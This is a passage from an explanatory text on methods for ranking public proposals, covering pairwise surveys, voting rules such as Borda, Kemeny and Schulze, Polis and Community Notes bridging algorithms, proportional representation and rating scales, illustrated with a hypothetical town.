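Salganik and Levy's full model took about 36 hours per survey to compute, so the website shows a simpler score: 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2). A new idea starts at 50, and one with a single win and no losses has 67. The simple score ignores how strong the opponents were, and someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence on it as someone who votes once. Still, the two scores correlated at about 0.95 in both surveys they studied.

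### New York, the OECD and New Jersey

New York ran one of those surveys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran the other, which asked people around the world which action in education mattered most. New Jersey used the same website in 2024.

| Survey | Participants | Responses | Ideas at the start | Ideas at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
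| New York, 2010–11 | 1,436 | 31,893 | 25 | 269 |
| OECD, 2010 | 1,668 | 28,852 | 60 | 285 |
| New Jersey, 2024 | 2,200 | nearly 68,000 | 96 | 96 |

Participants wrote eight of the top ten ideas in New York and seven of the top ten in the OECD survey. Their ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' own, but there were far more of them and their scores varied more, so they included most of the very good ideas as well as many bad ones. This is a strong argument for letting participants add ideas.

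Wording also helped some of the ideas win. New York's top idea was to keep the city's drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of drilling for gas and oil, in its watershed. City staff said they would have written "protect the watershed". Another popular idea was to connect ships in port to the electricity grid, with the claim that this would save the emissions of 12,000 cars per ship. Both ideas combine a proposal with a reason for it, so if the figure for the ships were wrong, nobody could tell how much support the proposal would lose.

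Some people voted far more than others. If Salganik and Levy had kept only each person's first ten responses, and dropped everyone who gave fewer, they would have lost about 75% of the data. Neither survey used a random sample, so the results describe only the people who took part.

The NJ AI Task Force, which New Jersey's governor set up in 2023, asked private-sector workers a factual question: what would be the biggest effect of generative AI on the state's workforce over the next five years? The task force wrote 96 statements itself, with the help of AI software that searched the web and extracted points from hundreds of white papers. Of the statements, 59 described problems and 37 described opportunities. Over three weeks, 2,200 people gave an average of about 31 responses each, or roughly 15 for every possible pair of statements.

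The workers surveyed were overwhelmingly pessimistic, and almost all of their top 50 statements were negative. The top five were about job insecurity, unemployment among older workers, financial trouble for displaced workers, the loss of entry-level tasks, and privacy law struggling to keep pace with AI surveillance. The task force notes that the survey was not representative.

This ranking fed into policy. *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024), by Citizens Foundation, which now runs All Our Ideas, describes how AI agents broke the workers' concerns into smaller problems and generated possible solutions, which experts and workshop participants then reviewed and voted on. The workers had ranked only the effects they expected, and their votes don't show the reasons for each fear.

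The method is now common. Citizens Foundation's *All Our Ideas* counts 30,957 surveys and about 69 million votes since 2010.

### Borda, Kemeny and Schulze

Even complete data don't settle the ranking. Suppose the town asks all 100 residents to rank all four proposals, and everyone puts the two proposals they approve at the top:

| Residents | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 22 in X | C, N, R, P |
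| 8 in X | N, C, R, P |
| 20 in X and 8 in Y | R, C, N, P |
| 4 in X | C, R, N, P |
| 5 in X | R, N, C, P |
| 1 in X | N, R, C, P |
| 24 in Y | P, N, R, C |
| 8 in Y | P, R, N, C |

With four proposals, the *Borda rule* gives a proposal three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. With *m* proposals, a first place is worth *m* − 1 points. The pavements win with 179 points, followed by night buses with 169, the car-free street with 156 and cheaper parking with 96. A Borda score is also the number of pairwise comparisons that a proposal wins, so the pavements win 179 of their 300 comparisons, or about 60%. The score in a pairwise wiki survey is essentially an estimate of this share.

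Another approach is to compare proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician behind the jury theorem. Most theorists think such a proposal should win, but there isn't always one. Suppose one voter ranks the car-free street first, night buses second and the pavements third. A second voter ranks night buses first, the pavements second and the car-free street third, and a third ranks the pavements first, the car-free street second and night buses third. Two of the three prefer the car-free street to night buses, two prefer night buses to the pavements, and two prefer the pavements to the car-free street. Each proposal therefore loses to one of the others, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

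The town's preferences also form a cycle. The car-free street beats night buses 54 to 46, night buses beat the pavements 55 to 45, and the pavements beat the car-free street 66 to 34. Cheaper parking loses to all three. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle. From the first two results alone, it would predict that the car-free street beats the pavements by about 59 to 41.

The *Kemeny rule* scores every possible ranking of the proposals by how often a resident puts a pair in the same order, and picks the ranking with the highest score. In the town, that ranking is N, R, C, P, with 371 agreements out of a possible 600. The second-best, R, C, N, P, has 369.

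The *Schulze rule* compares chains of majorities, where a chain is as strong as its smallest majority. Night buses beat the pavements with 55 votes and the pavements beat the car-free street with 66, so night buses have a chain of strength 55 to the car-free street. The car-free street's chain back is its direct win over night buses, with 54 votes. Night buses therefore rank higher, and the full result is again N, R, C, P.

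With the same 100 people, the car-free street comes first if the town counts approvals, the pavements come first under Borda, and night buses come first under Kemeny or Schulze.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can remove this kind of trouble. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's order of any two options must depend only on how individuals order those two. Third, no one person's preferences can always decide the result.

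Borda breaks the condition about pairs. If the 24 residents in Y who rank parking first and night buses second swapped the two, night buses would gain 24 points and overtake the pavements by 193 to 179, although nobody would have changed their view of night buses against pavements. Kemeny and Schulze break it too. They rank night buses above the car-free street, but if the town dropped the pavements from the list, the car-free street would beat night buses by 54 to 46. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to approval counts, which avoid the problem by ignoring how a person ranks the proposals they approve.

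Cycles may be uncommon in practice. In the Finnish consultation, 38 of the 41 topics had a Condorcet winner. However, 20 of those topics had four ideas or fewer, which makes a cycle less likely, and five had only two, which makes a cycle impossible.

### How many comparisons are enough

Ranking 100 proposals in full would be exhausting. Lee and colleagues showed that an organiser can approximate the Borda ranking with a simple procedure. The software repeatedly picks a random participant and two random proposals, asks the participant which is better, and gives the winner a point. After enough rounds, it ranks the proposals by points.

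For *m* ideas, (2*m*/ε²) × ln(2*m*/δ) comparisons in total are provably enough, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. An error of 0.05 means each idea's share of wins is off by at most five percentage points. The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, so the work per person shrinks as the group grows.

This guarantee is not very useful on its own. For 100 ideas, with an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 660,000 comparisons, or 660 each for 1,000 people. Sorting the whole list would take each person only about 525 comparisons.

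The Finnish data are much more encouraging. The 308 participants produced 72,003 comparisons across the 41 topics, most of them through short rankings. For each topic, Lee and colleagues shuffled the comparisons 100 times, added them one by one, and noted when the average error fell to 0.05. The number of comparisons needed rose linearly with the number of ideas, with each additional idea requiring roughly 191 more. Extrapolating to 100 ideas gives about 18,600 comparisons, or 19 each for 1,000 people. An error of 0.1 would take eight each.

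People usually quote these figures, but the largest Finnish topic had 15 ideas, so the figures for 100 are an extrapolation. They also assume that an error of 0.05 is acceptable. In the town, the pavements win 60% of their comparisons and night buses 56%, so an error of that size could reverse their order. Far fewer comparisons may be enough when the result is clear. In one Finnish topic, all 308 participants ranked the five proposals, and a random 281 of the resulting 3,080 comparisons produced the same order as the full set.

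The procedure also requires trust in the organiser. Earlier work showed that if an organiser wants to prove from the collected votes that an idea is close to the Borda winner, the number of comparisons per person must grow in proportion to the number of ideas. Random sampling avoids this by establishing the result only with high probability, which holds if the organiser really chose the people and pairs at random. An outsider who has the votes but can't check the random draw can't rule out that the organiser sent some proposals to voters likely to favour them.

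### Filling in the missing votes

The consultation platform Remesh estimates the votes that people didn't cast. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used it to develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. In each dialogue, participants said whether they agreed with some of one another's answers and, when shown two answers, which they preferred. Each of the three projects collected about 5,000 text responses and nearly 100,000 votes, or around 20 per response.

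In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) combine a language model with a latent factor model to predict the votes people didn't cast. The latter describes each person and each response with a short list of numbers and predicts a vote from how well the two lists match. The language model adds information from the text, so the system can learn about a new response from others with nearly the same meaning. They found that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and responses grow. This makes the method attractive for very large groups, if the predictions are good.

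An organiser can test the predictions by hiding some real votes and counting how many the model guesses correctly. But a model can score well and still be wrong about everyone who disagrees with their own group. Suppose it learns only that X mostly favours the car-free street and Y mostly doesn't, and fills in every vote on that basis. It is right about 86 of the 100 residents, and its total of 60 approvals is close to the true 62. Its 14 errors are the six people in X who don't approve the car-free street and the eight in Y who do.

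The model would fail in a different way on night buses. Since 60% of each group approves them, it would fill in a "yes" for everyone and report 100 approvals. If it instead recorded a probability of 0.6 for each resident, the total would be right, but the table would contain no information about any individual.

An inferred vote can help estimate what share of the group supports a proposal, but it can't replace a person's consent. It is especially unreliable as evidence of why someone supports a proposal. If a resident agrees with "run late buses so people can get to their shifts", a model that relies on similar wording might infer that they also agree with "run late buses so people can get home safely". The estimate of support for the buses would be fine, but the town would have credited the resident with a reason they may not hold.

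Small differences between estimates also deserve little weight. One results screen from the vaccine dialogue, with 273 participants, shows 11 consecutive responses at 55% agreement, including relying on official health bodies and avoiding the topic altogether.

Inference is safest for finding promising proposals, which people can then vote on directly. Konya and colleagues did this for the final guidelines. They asked about 1,000 new participants for each set about the finished text, and 75% to 81% supported it. Remesh's estimates influenced which ideas reached that stage, but the final figures came from direct votes on the finished text.

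### What pairwise votes can't show

Even when everyone compares every pair of options, the totals can hide how the group disagrees. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations ranking three options. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, so no method that uses only pairwise totals can distinguish scattered views from two opposing camps.

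Asking people to choose the best of three options distinguishes the two populations. Each option gets a third of the votes in the scattered population, while in the divided one A and C get half each and B gets none. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two common measures of disagreement need such three-way choices. The first is the variance of an option's position in people's rankings. The second is "divisiveness", which compares an option's score among people who prefer it to a given rival with its score among people who don't.

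They also prove that pairwise votes are sufficient if preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. But the model gives each option one strength for the whole population, so an organiser who uses it is assuming that the population isn't split into two opposing camps.

Three-way questions are easy to answer, since a participant only has to compare two options and then compare the winner with a third. But by Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula, estimating every three-way result among ten options to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 230,000 people if each answers one such question. A single trio takes about 960. Three-way questions therefore make sense only for proposals near the top of the list, or where there is some reason to suspect a split. Polis, which maps groups of people who vote alike, uses the pattern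 of each person's votes instead of pairwise totals.

The rules in this section also discard different parts of what people say:

| Rule | What it uses | What it discards | First place in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval count | Who approves each proposal | The order among approved proposals | Car-free street |
| Borda | Total pairwise wins | Which rivals a proposal beat | Pavements |
| Bradley-Terry | Pairwise wins and the strength of rivals | Cycles and opposing camps | Pavements |
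| Kemeny | The votes on every pair | Which residents hold which ranking | Night buses |
| Schulze | Chains of majorities | How large the majorities are beyond the weakest link | Night buses |

None of these rules uses reasons, and the choice of rule can increase the effect of a reason failing. Under Kemeny or Schulze, the town would build its plans around night buses. If the safety argument then failed, as in the earlier recount, the 36 residents who relied on it might each move night buses down to third place, just above cheaper parking. The pavements would then beat every other proposal head to head, and night buses would drop from first to third.

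## Ranking for agreement across groups and for proportional coverage

The rules in the last section don't take into account who supports each proposal. The car-free street has 62 approvals, but 54 of them come from X. If the town wants a proposal both groups can accept, or a short list on which nearly everyone finds something they want, it needs a rule that uses the rows of the approval matrix as well as the column totals.

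A *bridging rule* ranks a proposal by its support across groups that usually disagree. The simplest version scores each proposal by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Night buses (N) score 60%, the pavements (R) 40%, the car-free street (C) 20% and cheaper parking (P) 0%, so the ranking is N, R, C, P. Counting approvals gives C, N, R, P instead. The bridging rule gives group Y the same weight as group X, although Y has only 40 people.

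This rule requires knowing who belongs to which group. The town could ask, but people may not want to answer, and the organiser may ask about the wrong division. Polis and Community Notes instead infer people's viewpoints from their votes.

### How Polis decides what people see

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt and some statements from the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to other people's statements. A statement can be a proposal or a reason, and the software treats both the same way.

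Few participants vote on everything. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that where organisers kept letting in new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available. The software therefore has to choose which statements to show, and it does so at random with unequal chances. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for a statement's priority, and Gelauff found the same formula in the current code:

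priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, *a* is (agrees + 1)/(*S* + 2) and *p* is (passes + 1)/(*S* + 2). *E*, the "extremity", is large for statements that separate people on Polis's map of opinions. The last term raises the priority of new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and to 2 after fifteen. A statement with twice the priority of another is twice as likely to come up next.

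The formula favours agreement. Of two statements with ten votes and the same extremity, one that everybody agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown as one that everybody disagreed with. A few early passes can also cause a statement to be shown rarely for a long time. *Comment Routing*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but mentions a debate over whether expert statements also attract passes because of their technical language. If they do, a well-informed reason against a popular proposal could be among the first statements to be shown less often.

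Gelauff found that a bug disabled the formula from March 2025 to July 2026, giving every statement the same chance of being shown, as had been the case by design before 2018. Anyone comparing conversations from different years needs to know this, since the date affected which statements people saw.

### From votes to groups

Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row per participant and a column per statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, Polis fills in that statement's average vote. Such gaps are common. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, participants voted on about 5% of the statements on average (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2023, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*). Polis leaves out most people who have cast fewer than seven votes because their rows would consist almost entirely of averages.

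The next step, principal component analysis, reduces each row to two coordinates. It finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. Participants with few votes still end up too close to the centre, so Polis multiplies each position by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance from the centre.

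Polis then groups the people on this map with k-means, which places a set number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats until the groups settle. It tries between two and five groups and picks the number for which people are closest to their own group relative to the others. To stop the display from flickering, Polis changes the number only after a new one has come out best four times in a row.

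In the Uber consultation this produced two groups, one for Uber and one against it, but nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to raise the quality of taxis. The two dimensions captured only 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so any division that showed up mainly in the other 72% could not affect the groups.

### Group-informed consensus

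With the groups settled, Polis scores each statement for agreement across them. For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees, and it multiplies these estimates:

consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted. Small and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus", and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same formula under its current name. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) mistakenly swaps the constants, printing (agrees + 2)/(votes + 1), which would give a group with no votes a probability of 2.

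Suppose the groups are X and Y, and everyone in the town votes on all four proposals, disagreeing with any they don't approve. Night buses score 37/62 × 25/42, or 0.36. The pavements score 0.20, the car-free street 0.19 and cheaper parking 0.01. Ranking by the lowest group rate gives the same order, but here the pavements are barely ahead of the car-free street, because multiplying lets strong support in one group make up for weak support in another.

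A group's size has little effect on its weight in the score. If five people form their own group and all oppose a statement, their factor of 1/7 cuts the score by 86%, even if a thousand others agree. The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

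The bigger problem is that Polis would have no information about X and Y. Running k-means with two groups on the town's 100 ballots instead separates the 60 people who approve night buses from the 40 who don't.

| | Approval in X | Approval in Y | Consensus, groups X and Y | Consensus, groups from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night buses (N) | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Pavements (R) | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
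| Car-free street (C) | 90% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Cheaper parking (P) | 0% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The night bus proposal drops from first to last in the ranking even though no one changes their vote. A method that groups people by differences in their votes tends to split them along the proposals that divide them most evenly, so those proposals look divisive because of how the groups were formed.

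The example exaggerates the effect. Small and colleagues say the method needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, and with that many statements each one has less influence. But The Computational Democracy Project warns that the metric can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The project adds in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to find groups, and that k-means finds only a limited range of patterns but is predictable and easy to interpret.

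Polis always reports between two and five groups, even when a crowd has no real division. It also starts each update from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. The new numbers aren't necessarily better, but a headline such as "the public split into two camps" may depend heavily on the software.

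Polis has other limits as a ranking tool. Small and colleagues say it does worse than All Our Ideas at ranking a set of approaches, because agreeing with a statement doesn't show how important the statement is. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see partial results while they vote, which makes it unclear whether Polis measures opinion or helps build consensus. For the town, Polis would be more useful for finding possible points of agreement than for putting them in a final order.

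### Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if it does well among people with different viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues described the basic model in 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

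The first term, μ, is the average rating, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale that the model learns from the ratings alone. If both are on the same side, the product of these two terms is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the support that remains after accounting for viewpoint and generosity. The fitting procedure penalises a large *i*ₙ more heavily than a large *f*ₙ, so a note that only one side likes gets a low score. In the published version, a note needed a score of about 0.40 to count as helpful.

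A rough version for the town puts everyone in X at +1 and everyone in Y at −1 and ignores the penalties. Each proposal's score, before subtracting the average, is then the midpoint between its two group rates: 60% for night buses, 55% for the car-free street, 45% for the pavements and 40% for cheaper parking. The car-free street moves ahead of the pavements into second place, although only 20% of Y approves it, so two rules that both reward support across divides can rank different proposals second.

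Raters also tick reasons for or against a note from a fixed list, for example that it cites good sources or that it contains opinion or speculation. Polis does not collect such reasons. The list works because every note serves the same purpose, so the same few qualities matter each time. A town would need a separate list for each proposal, because the reasons for night buses differ from the reasons for new paving.

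In 2025, Meta began testing its own notes in the United States, starting from X's open-source algorithm. The same year, X opened a pilot in which AI systems write notes and people still rate them.

### Justified representation

A bridging rule can rank a proposal low even when one group strongly supports it. Group X is keen on the car-free street and group Y on cheaper parking, but ranking by the lowest group rate puts both proposals at the bottom because the other group dislikes them. If the town can carry out several proposals, it might prefer a list that gives each group something it wants.

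Counting approvals doesn't guarantee proportional coverage. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a discussion in which 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another. A list of the most approved comments would come entirely from the first set.

*Justified representation* rules this out. It requires that when *k* proposals are chosen for *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same proposal includes someone who approves at least one of the chosen proposals. If the list has five places, 20% of the participants is a large enough group, so at least one of the 49% must approve a chosen proposal.

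This requirement is weak. If the town chooses two proposals, a group needs 50 people to qualify. Even the two least popular proposals, the pavements and cheaper parking, pass because only 30 residents approve neither. Every other pair passes too.

Revel and colleagues studied the same property in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025). When they chose eight items, one or two were typically enough to satisfy it, so it did not constrain the other six or seven. Organisers can therefore fill those places by another rule.

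*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) repeats a standard example of the weakness of justified representation. Applied to the town, two of three residents approve only the car-free street and night buses, the third approves only the pavements and cheaper parking, and the list has three places. A list of the car-free street, the pavements and cheaper parking satisfies justified representation, yet two of its three places go to suggestions that only the third resident approves.

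*Balanced justified representation*, which Fish and colleagues introduced in *Generative Social Choice* (2024), fixes this by dividing people among the chosen proposals. A list passes if everyone can be assigned to one chosen proposal, with about *n*/*k* people per proposal, without leaving any group of *n*/*k* people who all approve the same proposal but are each assigned to one they don't approve. In the example each proposal gets one person, so one of the first two residents is assigned to the pavements or parking, which they don't approve, and the list fails.

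Hafid and colleagues state a stricter condition, which requires at least one member of the group to be assigned to the proposal its members share. Their algorithm follows the looser idea. No list of two proposals could meet the stricter condition if all 100 residents approved the same proposal, because 50 of them would have to be assigned to the other one, and that group would have no member assigned to the proposal they share.

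*Extended justified representation* strengthens the original in another way. If a group is large enough to deserve two places and its members all approve the same two proposals, at least one member must approve at least two proposals on the list. The same rule applies with three or more in place of two.

### Coverage and proportional approval voting

The most direct way to leave nobody out is to choose the list on which the most people approve at least one item. With two places to fill, that list is night buses and the pavements, since all 100 residents approve one or the other.

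Checking every possible list soon becomes impractical, so organisers often use a *greedy coverage rule*. It picks the most approved proposal, sets that proposal's supporters aside, picks the proposal with the most support among the rest, and so on. In the town, it picks the car-free street first. Of the 38 remaining residents, 32 approve cheaper parking and 30 approve night buses, so parking comes second. The list covers 94 people, which is close to the best possible, but it includes the proposal with the fewest approvals and one that nobody in X approves.

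*Proportional approval voting* (PAV) also counts people's second and third approved items, but at a lower value. A person contributes 1 point if they approve one proposal on the list, 1 + 1/2 if they approve two, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if they approve three. The list with the most points wins. The car-free street and night buses get 107 points, because 62 people approve exactly one of them and 30 approve both. Night buses and the pavements get 103, because 94 people approve exactly one and six approve both. PAV always satisfies extended justified representation.

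| Rule | Pair | Approve at least one | Approve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval count | C and N | 92 | 30 |
| PAV | C and N | 92 | 30 |
| Best coverage | N and R | 100 | 6 |
| Lowest group approval | N and R | 100 | 6 |
| Greedy coverage | C and P | 94 | 0 |

Coverage and the lowest group rate agree here by coincidence, since coverage doesn't use X and Y. The pavements do well on coverage because most of their supporters don't want night buses.

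The choice between coverage and PAV depends on how much a second approved proposal is worth to someone who already has one. It counts for nothing under coverage and half as much as the first under PAV. Under PAV, eight residents in Y who want only the pavements and cheaper parking get nothing, so that 30 people in X can get both of their choices. That seems hard on the eight if the town will only ever carry out two proposals, and easier to defend if they can expect their turn next year.

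### What incomplete votes can guarantee

These rules need to know which people approve which combinations of proposals. Approval totals aren't enough, and most of the votes are usually missing.

Halpern and colleagues use a simple case to show that approval rates alone are not enough to choose a proportional list. Half of the participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve comments 2 and 3, and the organiser can choose two. The list must include comment 1, or half of the participants will approve nothing on it. But all three comments have 50% approval, and the organiser can only tell them apart by asking the same people about at least two of them. With hundreds of comments, an organiser who decides in advance which ones each person will see is unlikely to show the right ones to the same people.

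In the general case, if the organiser fixes the questions beforehand, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would then require about 2,000 times as many people.

Using earlier votes to choose which comments to show next helps a great deal. The method of Halpern and colleagues keeps a draft list and shows each new participant the whole list along with a few other comments. It uses their votes to estimate how much each outside comment would add to the PAV score, then replaces the listed comment that contributes least with the outside comment that would add most. It stops when no outside comment would add enough. With high probability the final list satisfies extended justified representation, and the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than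 the number of comments. However, each participant has to vote on more comments than the list holds.

That growth rate leaves out a very large constant. With 100 comments, five places, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, the formula gives about 2.2 billion participants. Protecting only groups twice the usual size reduces this to about 6.5 million, which is still too many for any town to rely on the guarantee itself.

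Their experiments are far more useful. They used 13 Polis conversations with 87 to 1,000 voters, filled in the missing votes statistically to simulate the process, and had each voter judge 20 comments. They removed comments that more than 60% approved, because these make representation easy. An improved version of the method, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often, met a sufficient condition for the guarantee in 83% of the tests. Choosing the most approved comments met it in 62%, even though that rule used every vote.

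A test on Reddit combined voters from a general politics forum and a conservative one. When ten comments were selected, approval counting left about a quarter of the voters with at most one comment they approved, while PAV, using complete data, left fewer than 10% with so few. However, only about 40% of voters had seven or more approved comments under PAV, compared with about 60% under approval counting.

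To use the method, an organiser has to control which comments people see, but Polis already controls this for its own purposes. Halpern and colleagues suggest dividing the slots or the participants between the two systems. They also note that the guarantee doesn't cover comments that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them, so it makes sense to close submissions before voting ends.

### How the rules compare on American opinions about protest

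Hafid and colleagues ran several of these rules on the same real data, and compared them on lists of different lengths. The data came from Remesh, where US participants had answered six questions about protests. Each question had 105 to 307 participants and about as many opinions as people. The researchers called two of the questions controversial because five random opinions left more than 20% of participants with nothing they approved.

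| Rule | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval count | About as much agreement across political groups as the proportional rules | Left as many people unrepresented as a random list, or more; covered the range of opinions worst |
| Lowest group approval | Most agreement across political groups; better than approval count on representation | Usually left more people unrepresented than the proportional rules; needs data on political views |
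| Diversity (picks opinions with very different supporters) | Covered the range of opinions best, with least repetition | No guarantee for any group |
| Justified representation, plain and balanced | Left few people unrepresented on short lists | Sometimes fell behind diversity on medium-length lists |
| Balanced representation with a diversity condition | Usually the best representation with two or three opinions; little repetition | Weaker coverage of opinions on longer lists for the uncontroversial questions |

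Approval counting did strikingly poorly. The most popular opinions tend to have the same supporters, so adding a second one to the list mostly represents people whom the list already represents. A random list spreads its choices more widely. The results clearly favour the proportional rules for an organiser with room for only two or three opinions, unless the aim is to find one statement that every political group accepts.

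Hafid and colleagues' own rule performs best, but its diversity condition is odd. It treats two opinions as near-duplicates even if up to 80% of participants judged them differently. By that standard, the town's car-free street and night buses are near-duplicates, because only 62 residents approve one without the other. The condition may therefore remove less real repetition than its name suggests.

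A bigger concern is that Remesh had inferred most of the votes, and the researchers counted every probability of at least 0.5 as an approval. This can turn 60% support into unanimity, as in the night bus example in the previous section. Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison with complete votes from a British study and got broadly the same results. But that study used groups of five people with five opinions each, and they point out that nobody needs a rule to make a short list from so few opinions.

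Like any test on stored data, this one measures only whether people approved something on the list. It can't show whether they would have felt represented by it, or would have voted differently after seeing the first results. Gelauff mentions one randomised trial, Venkat (2024), that did ask participants how well represented they felt. A nationally representative sample saw summaries from Polis and from a social choice algorithm, and felt better represented by the algorithm's summaries. This is only one trial, but its result agrees with the comparison on stored data.

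### Does agreement across groups mean shared reasons?

Opposing groups can support the same suggestion without any deeper agreement. Night buses, for example, come first under the lowest group rate, although X and Y want them for different reasons. Groups that usually disagree often differ in their circumstances and values, so there is more reason to expect different motives behind their agreement than behind agreement within one group.

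This makes a bridging rule sensitive to which reason fails. Night buses originally score 60%. In the earlier recount, the safety argument fails, all 36 supporters in X withdraw, and night buses drop from first to joint last with cheaper parking. If instead half of the supporters in each group had relied on safety, losing them would leave 30% approval in both groups, and night buses would still come second, behind the pavements on 40%.

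Without the 36 approvals, the results of the proportional rules would change too, with both best coverage and PAV choosing the car-free street and cheaper parking. The town's list would no longer include something both groups wanted. It would instead contain a favourite from each group, and those two proposals conflict over cars.

Polis can partly show why people agree, because they can submit reasons as statements for others to vote on. In the Uber consultation, both groups saw safety as a top priority but disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer. The town could likewise put "Night buses would make it safer to get home" to a vote. But people can agree with a reason without it being why they support a proposal. A night-shift worker in Y may think the buses are safer and still want them only for getting to work.

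## Weighing how strongly people feel

Counting approvals gives the shift worker who needs night buses the same say as a neighbour who vaguely likes the idea. To tell them apart, the town has to ask how strongly people feel or infer it from what they write. It also has to define "conviction", which can mean at least four things.

*Intensity of preference* is how much someone would gain or lose if the proposal went ahead. *Confidence* is how sure they are of a judgement, such as that late buses would reduce attacks. *Willingness to sacrifice* is what they would give up for the proposal, such as money or the chance to back something else. The fourth is how much they talk.

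People often have one kind of conviction without another. The shift worker may want the buses badly but doubt that many people would ride them. A neighbour with free afternoons may post twelve messages about a parking charge that costs them a few pounds a year. A rule that suits one kind of conviction can give meaningless results when an organiser applies it to another.

### Mean and median ratings

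The simplest way to measure how strongly people feel is to ask them. For example, a town could have residents rate each proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour) and count a missing rating as 0.

| | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night buses (N) | 60 at +2 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Pavements (R) | 46 at +1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Cheaper parking (P) | 32 at +3, 60 at −1 | 0.36 | −1 |
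| Car-free street (C) | 62 at +1, 32 at −3 | −0.34 | 1 |

The car-free street has the most supporters but the lowest mean rating, because its supporters care mildly and its 32 opponents care a lot. That result is reasonable if people rate honestly and everyone means the same thing by +2. The star ratings in the Finnish consultation gave reason to doubt that people use a rating scale the same way.

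People also give up nothing by choosing an extreme rating, so they can exaggerate. If all 62 backers of the car-free street rated it +3, its mean would rise to 0.90, moving it into second place. If everyone gave +3 to each proposal they supported and −3 to each they opposed, the means would be 1.80 for night buses, 1.38 for the pavements, 0.90 for the car-free street and −0.84 for parking. These means would depend only on how many people are for and against each proposal, so the ratings would no longer show how strongly people feel.

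The median is the middle rating when all 100 are in order, and it is much harder for a few people to move. If one backer of the car-free street switches from +1 to +3, the mean rises by 0.02 and the median stays the same. The median changes only if at least 50 of the 62 backers switch. If all 62 do, it jumps to 3 and the car-free street beats night buses. Under the mean, the street's backers could not put it ahead of night buses however much they exaggerated. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects. The car-free street's median is 1 whether its opponents rate it −1 or −3.

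Counting silence as 0 distorts both the median and the mean. A proposal that fewer than half of the residents mention always has a median of 0, so in a consultation with hundreds of proposals almost every median would be 0. Under the mean, the car-free street ranks below a proposal that nobody has read. Leaving silent people out is no better, because five enthusiasts at +3 would give their idea a perfect score if nobody contradicted them. The town needs to record which proposals each resident was shown, so that it can distinguish people who saw a proposal and felt neutral from people who never saw it.

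### Making conviction costly

People exaggerate less when a strong opinion uses up something they value. In *quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, participants buy votes for or against proposals, and the price rises with the square of the number:

cost of *v* votes = *v*²

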